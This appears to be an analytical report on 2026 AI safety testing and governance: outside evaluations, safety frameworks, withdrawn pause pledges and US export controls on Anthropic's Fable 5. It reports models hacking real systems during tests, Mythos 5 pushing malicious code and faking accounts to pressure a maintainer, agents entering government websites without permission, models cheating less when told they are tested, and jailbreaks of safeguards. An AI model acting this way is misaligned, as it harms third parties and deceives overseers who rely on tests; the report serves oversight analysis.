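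The most alarming result of the year came on 1 December, after the launch, when UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network. It had stronger security than earlier networks, and its builders had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only that summer, failed every time.

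The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that UK AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The finding can help companies defend their networks, but it could hardly affect the launches, because OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra almost three months earlier and released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier.

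Timing also limited the effect of METR's most direct disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

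| Tester and model | What the developer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, early Claude Opus 4 | Released a later version after a repair already under way | Safeguards changed, perhaps not because of Apollo |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Fixed two flaws within a business day | Safeguards changed after launch |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 | Says it dealt with the jailbreaks before public release | Safeguards changed |
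| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Supplied a version that refused the dangerous requests | Safeguards changed |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Went ahead | Finding published only |
| METR, Anthropic's July models | No known change to a release | Finding published only |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Had already released both | Finding published only |

No tester's finding clearly delayed or stopped a release in these cases, though some private warnings may have. The published pattern makes sense because engineers can close a hole in a safeguard within days, but they have no quick fix when a tester finds that a model cheats or is very good at hacking. The company would have to retrain the model, restrict it or wait, all of which cost far more.

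### What a clean result proves

Testers often find nothing wrong, and a simple calculation shows how much reassurance that gives. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If people use the product a million times a day, the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but testers would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

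OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol give a more realistic example. The company tried the model on real coding tasks from its own employees. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of them, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, a tester who ran 300 similar tasks would have a 47% chance of seeing no such case, while a million tasks a day would produce about 2,500 cases daily.

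The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither holds in practice. Failures cluster because someone who finds a way past a safeguard can repeat it thousands of times and tell others. Attackers search for the worst cases, which are rare in a random sample of mostly easy ones. Customers also bring languages, long conversations and connected software that no tester tried, and the developer keeps changing the product after launch. Tests by expert attackers may instead overstate how often the product fails in normal use, because these testers try much harder than ordinary customers to make it fail.

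This is a good reason for testers to look for failures instead of collecting trials in which the safeguard works. Even 300 refusals are only weak evidence that a safeguard is sound, and a single universal jailbreak proves that it can be bypassed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with customers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness weakens evaluations as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models improve. One of the main ways to detect it is to read the model's chain of thought, but outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

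Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed tests less often, which would make it easier to test, or it may have noticed them without saying so, which would make it much harder. Transformer reports that OpenAI raised the second possibility in its own system card.

Other models express suspicion of a test more openly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion doesn't necessarily spoil a test, since a well-behaved model might suspect one and act no differently. Anthropic's researchers used a more relevant measure. They looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared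 with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other test results for the effect of awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on whether Anthropic's models cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice gave the models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a tester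 could see only a fifth of the cheating that customers would, and a company could mistake a model that is better at recognising tests for a more honest one.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that, given this problem, developers should rely less on pre-launch tests and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use. That seems right for models that stay on a company's servers, but not for those whose weights are published.

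### When the test itself does harm

Outside testing can also create the danger it is meant to reveal. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. The model had reached the internet because an independent company working with Meta on routine safety testing had misconfigured something, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.

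*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the cases. Staff found the fourth after METR, an outside evaluator, asked for transcripts. While assembling them, and before METR had analysed anything, staff came across a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

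UK AISI made a different mistake. Between 25 and 28 July it tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, and deliberately gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

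Evaluation awareness made this worse, because the model often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. When UK AISI researchers recreated the situation, Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models. It recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is unreal. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying that the model thought it was being tested.

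UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were necessary, but a sealed environment looks less like the real world, so a model that is good at spotting tests may recognise it more easily.

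Testers also hold access keys and confidential information that thieves may want. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information was taken, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A developer can fairly ask for strong security before sharing an unreleased model, but it can also use security as an excuse to refuse, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which it was doing.

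### Testing by permission

Permission to test a model can depend on governments as well as companies. In September 2026 the White House asked that US testing of new models come before UK AISI's. The British and American institutes had earlier tested models together, according to UK AISI. In late 2024 they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and as recently as July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. The institute that tests second has less time, and when an evaluation lasts about three weeks, even one week's wait would remove much of the chance to find a fault, report it and check the repair.

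Anthropic's refusal that same month to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release worried both the institute and the British government, eWeek reports, citing people who spoke to the Financial Times. UK AISI had not yet resumed its highest-risk hacking tests, so the lost access may have mattered less for those than for its other work. But the refusal left the most experienced government tester with no say on a leading model, and British law gave it no power to require access.

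The refusal was not permanent, as UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Anthropic notes that it and other companies have also signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge and still turn away any particular tester, including one that criticised its last model.

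## Whether companies keep safety promises that nobody can enforce

No outside tester can insist on a delay, so the public depends heavily on the company's own promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

A safety framework is a company's written version of this promise. The company names a danger, such as attacks on computer networks, and sets a threshold for how capable a model can be before that danger becomes serious. It describes the tests that would show whether a model has reached the threshold and the safeguards the model would then need. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company has to stop.

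OpenAI followed these steps in the summer of 2026 to assess the danger of hacking by its model Astra. As OpenAI explained in August, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra with benchmarks and assessments by specialists. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a newer version from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model was over the threshold.

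OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added monitoring that can stop the model if it acts without permission, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which may be correct. It also wrote the threshold and chose the safeguards, and nobody outside the company had a formal say in how many systems count as "many" or whether 91.5% was enough.

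Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so these promises are no longer purely voluntary. But the developer can still legally withdraw an inconvenient promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end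 of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, just ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
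| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of danger the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that cost little or helped to sell the product. Reporting what a model can do is ordinary marketing, and all 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Protecting model weights is expensive and impresses few customers, and had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be more than 21%.

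These scores measure disclosure, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything. A company could guard its weights very well, say nothing for security reasons and score zero. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual abuse material there. The average score of 53% means that an outsider trying to check whether companies kept their promises would often have found no evidence. That is a poor result for promises made publicly to a government, but it doesn't show that companies broke the other 47% of them.

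The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. They would probably have scored well without the Forum, since they are among the richest and most closely watched developers, and four of them founded it in the same month that they signed. The Forum may still have improved their conduct, because it publishes guidance intended partly to help companies keep such commitments.

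At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from xAI, which promised a final version within three months and took six. More than a year after the deadline, the Chinese company Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety. The reviewers also told Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full one. Both companies had signed the commitments in Seoul. Still, only a few companies had a framework before the summit,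 so the commitments probably persuaded some of the others to write one.

The promise not to deploy is much weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own threshold and can move it when it gets close without breaking the promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher who asked not to be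 named thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. That is a fair defence of dropping persuasion, but it doesn't justify the clause about rivals.

Companies have also published system cards late or not at all, although the White House commitments included a public report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its card, explaining that the release was experimental. xAI sold access to Grok 4 for about six weeks without one. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. On a strict reading OpenAI kept its promise, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, but few customers would have known about that limit.

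The leading developers have improved since then. OpenAI published cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it launched them. By then SB 53 required a report at launch, so the improvement may be due more to the law than to the promise.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. This was perhaps the clearest such promise from any large developer. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry.

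Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It added that no company could achieve the strongest protection against theft without government help.

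The argument about competition is reasonable, since rivals a few months behind would soon catch up with a company that paused. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise shortly before it had a model that it considered too dangerous to sell without restrictions.

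The change also weakened the position of outside testers. The old policy required Anthropic to stop training if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, so testers with evidence of this could have shown that the company had to stop. Anthropic now promises regular Risk Reports and some outside review, so testers and readers learn more than before, but nothing they learn obliges the company to pause.

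### Models that companies held back in 2026

| Decision | What prompted it | What outsiders could check | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability | The ability, through partners and UK AISI | About two months, until it released a successor with safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face | Very little | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run |
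| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability | The ability, through outside testers | 27 days from announcement to release |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Concerns among its own researchers | Very little | 50 days, until it released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a company will give up sales when no law requires it to. The model found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. UK AISI's own tests in the same month supported the claim that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models.

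But the safety framework was not the reason for this restraint, since Anthropic stated in the system card that its policy did not require it to withhold the model. So the company held back within two months of withdrawing its written promise to do so, which suggests that a written policy is a poor guide to what managers will do. Withholding the model probably cost less than it appears to have. The partners included some of the largest potential customers, the decision brought Anthropic enormous publicity, and a public version that helped someone attack a hospital could have been ruinous. The restriction lasted until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Within days, the US government ordered the company to suspend it.

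In August OpenAI disclosed a training pause and a slowdown on Astra, but only the slowdown came from its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to hold back development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra the day after reaching it, which is quick for an awkward disclosure about its next product. Nobody outside the company knows when it originally planned to launch Astra, so the 27 days may overstate or understate the real delay.

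OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that incident. The models that did were working inside OpenAI, which had monitored only some of the training and testing runs that used software tools. In July, after failures in real use, OpenAI had also stopped its staff from using a new model built for long tasks, and it then built new tests from those failures. In both cases the company learned about the danger when something went wrong, and it has since acknowledged that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

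Outsiders had some influence on the pause, mostly because Hugging Face had reported the attack. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's word "pacing" echoes the public letter that called for coordinated pacing between countries. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for such coordination, which is very close to what the letter's signers had asked for. OpenAI may well have taken its vocabulary from them, but the break-in explains the decision to pause much better.

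OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. No outsider has confirmed these claims, or even that training stopped. If they are roughly right, the company made a substantial sacrifice while its main competitor did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were solid enough and it didn't need to slow down.

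OpenAI's pause complicates the argument Anthropic made in February that a developer gains little by stopping alone. OpenAI stopped alone, and about two weeks after disclosing the pause it launched a model that its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place among the leaders by pausing. But the pause lasted only weeks, and a company that stopped for a year might fare very differently.

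OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public in September because of worries inside the company, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance this against the risk that it would act without authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

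OpenAI announced the halt a day before executives from several AI companies met President Trump to discuss safety, so it also had a political reason to look careful. Outsiders can't tell how much that mattered, because the company published no test results that would let anyone judge the decision. Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

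Barez's warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). SecureBio found a lapse in a pre-release version, which suggests that a delay to fix one kind of behaviour doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safer in other ways.

Companies behaved better in these cases than a cynic would have predicted, and they probably gave something up in all four. But they acted on faults or abilities that their own staff could identify, or on an accident, and no expert body clearly prompted any of the decisions. They also expected to resume within weeks or months. The large developers have been weakening their promise to hold back a finished model for as long as the danger lasts, and nobody has yet tested whether a company would do so.

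### Publicity as a means of enforcement

The Future of Life Institute tries to make companies keep their promises by grading them in public. The Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety mostly covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under human control. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Seven independent reviewers then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

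| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

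The reviewers criticised all the leading companies' frameworks for vague thresholds or unclear authority to stop a release. They told OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' approval. They also found that recent offers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to support a pause depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that everybody could verify. None of the offers defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide to end it.

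Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are very concerned about advanced AI. The panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement that CAIS published in 2023. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 together with the CAIS Action Fund. A panel with different views might well have given higher grades for existential safety, where the reviewers had to judge plans for systems that don't exist yet.

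The choice of indicators is a more serious problem. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but a developer could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models carefully. Reviewers also weight each indicator as they see fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so a company would have trouble working out which change would raise its grade. The written recommendations are much more useful for that.

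Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can build in the controls their work requires. It added that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on protecting safeguards from retraining, which is very hard once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, and Alibaba and Z.ai got better grades even though they also release open models. Developers also have more reason to test open models before release, since they can't withdraw them afterwards.

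There is little evidence that a poor grade has changed any company's practice. The most plausible example is Meta, which got a D in the winter edition, then published a more detailed safety framework, answered the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies, including Meta, updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those legal requirements are a more likely cause than the grade. xAI and DeepSeek also got Ds in the winter edition, and both then fell to an F.

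Anthropic also has not followed the reviewers' advice to restore its promise to pause, since CAIS was still complaining in November that the promise was missing. OpenAI came closer to following a recommendation. In July the reviewers told it to assess the risks of using models internally before wide use instead of afterwards, and in August it extended its monitoring of internal work. The company attributes the change to the Hugging Face incident and its suspicions about Astra, and there is no reason to doubt this.

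Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but no company confirmed this in the article. He added that more than half the companies answered it this time, after almost no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. That may be true, but answering a survey demands far less of a company than delaying a model.

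## What governments can do to a release that expert bodies cannot

A government can order a company to take a model off the market. The United States first did this to a frontier model in June 2026. Congress had passed no law on AI releases, so officials used export law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to selected organisations that defend computer networks. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source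 close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

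The next day, Anthropic's source says, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

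The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, who advises the White House, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's source says that officials never explained the threat. Both accounts may be partly true, because officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable and the company thought the fault was minor.

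The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic on that last point. Anthropic says the technique was to ask Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, three less capable models, one of them Chinese, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter gave no details that would let an outsider check it.

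Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that this kind of assessment is the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A strong safeguard can still have a flaw, but the researchers' reported view makes the emergency harder to understand.

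The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

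This is the clearest case so far of an outsider's finding leading to a frontier model's removal from the market. But Amazon is hardly an expert body. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to the company's models, and its chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary within a day. When UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, a more serious kind of fault, OpenAI repaired them and no government withdrew the model. How serious a finding was seems to have mattered less than who heard about it and when.

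### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence for particular exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It can do so through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company.

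The directive is lawful only if export law covers the model and letting a person use it is an export. Both claims were new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Commerce relied partly on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as sending the technology to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives reasons to doubt that the concept fits, because a Fable user types a question and reads an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

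The government's best reply is that the technology does in a sense leak out through distillation, when a rival trains a model on Fable's answers. According to the essay, however, engineers can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, with a lot of work, and the deemed export rule expressly excludes such programs. The directive also covered citizens of every foreign country, although the regulation it cited concerns a short list of adversaries. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

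Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of sensitive technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

None of this helped Anthropic in June. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls. A company that ignores such a letter risks criminal penalties, and one that waits for a judge may lose more in sales than the case is worth. Even a legally weak order can keep a product off the market for weeks.

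### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected a staggered release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend networks. The company also judged the model to be below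 its own Critical threshold for hacking.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the company opened the model to everyone on 9 July. This was 13 days after the first partners got access.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official is right about the law. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the government had shut down its main competitor's best model, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. The Center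 for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary only in name, which seems a fair description of at least June and July.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order on reviewing new models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

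The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise a compulsory licence. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

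Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could prevent UK AISI from testing American models before release.

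Large companies know more than small ones about the government's secret AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. Under one known provision, nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). For these models, only a review before release could help, and a developer can decline it.

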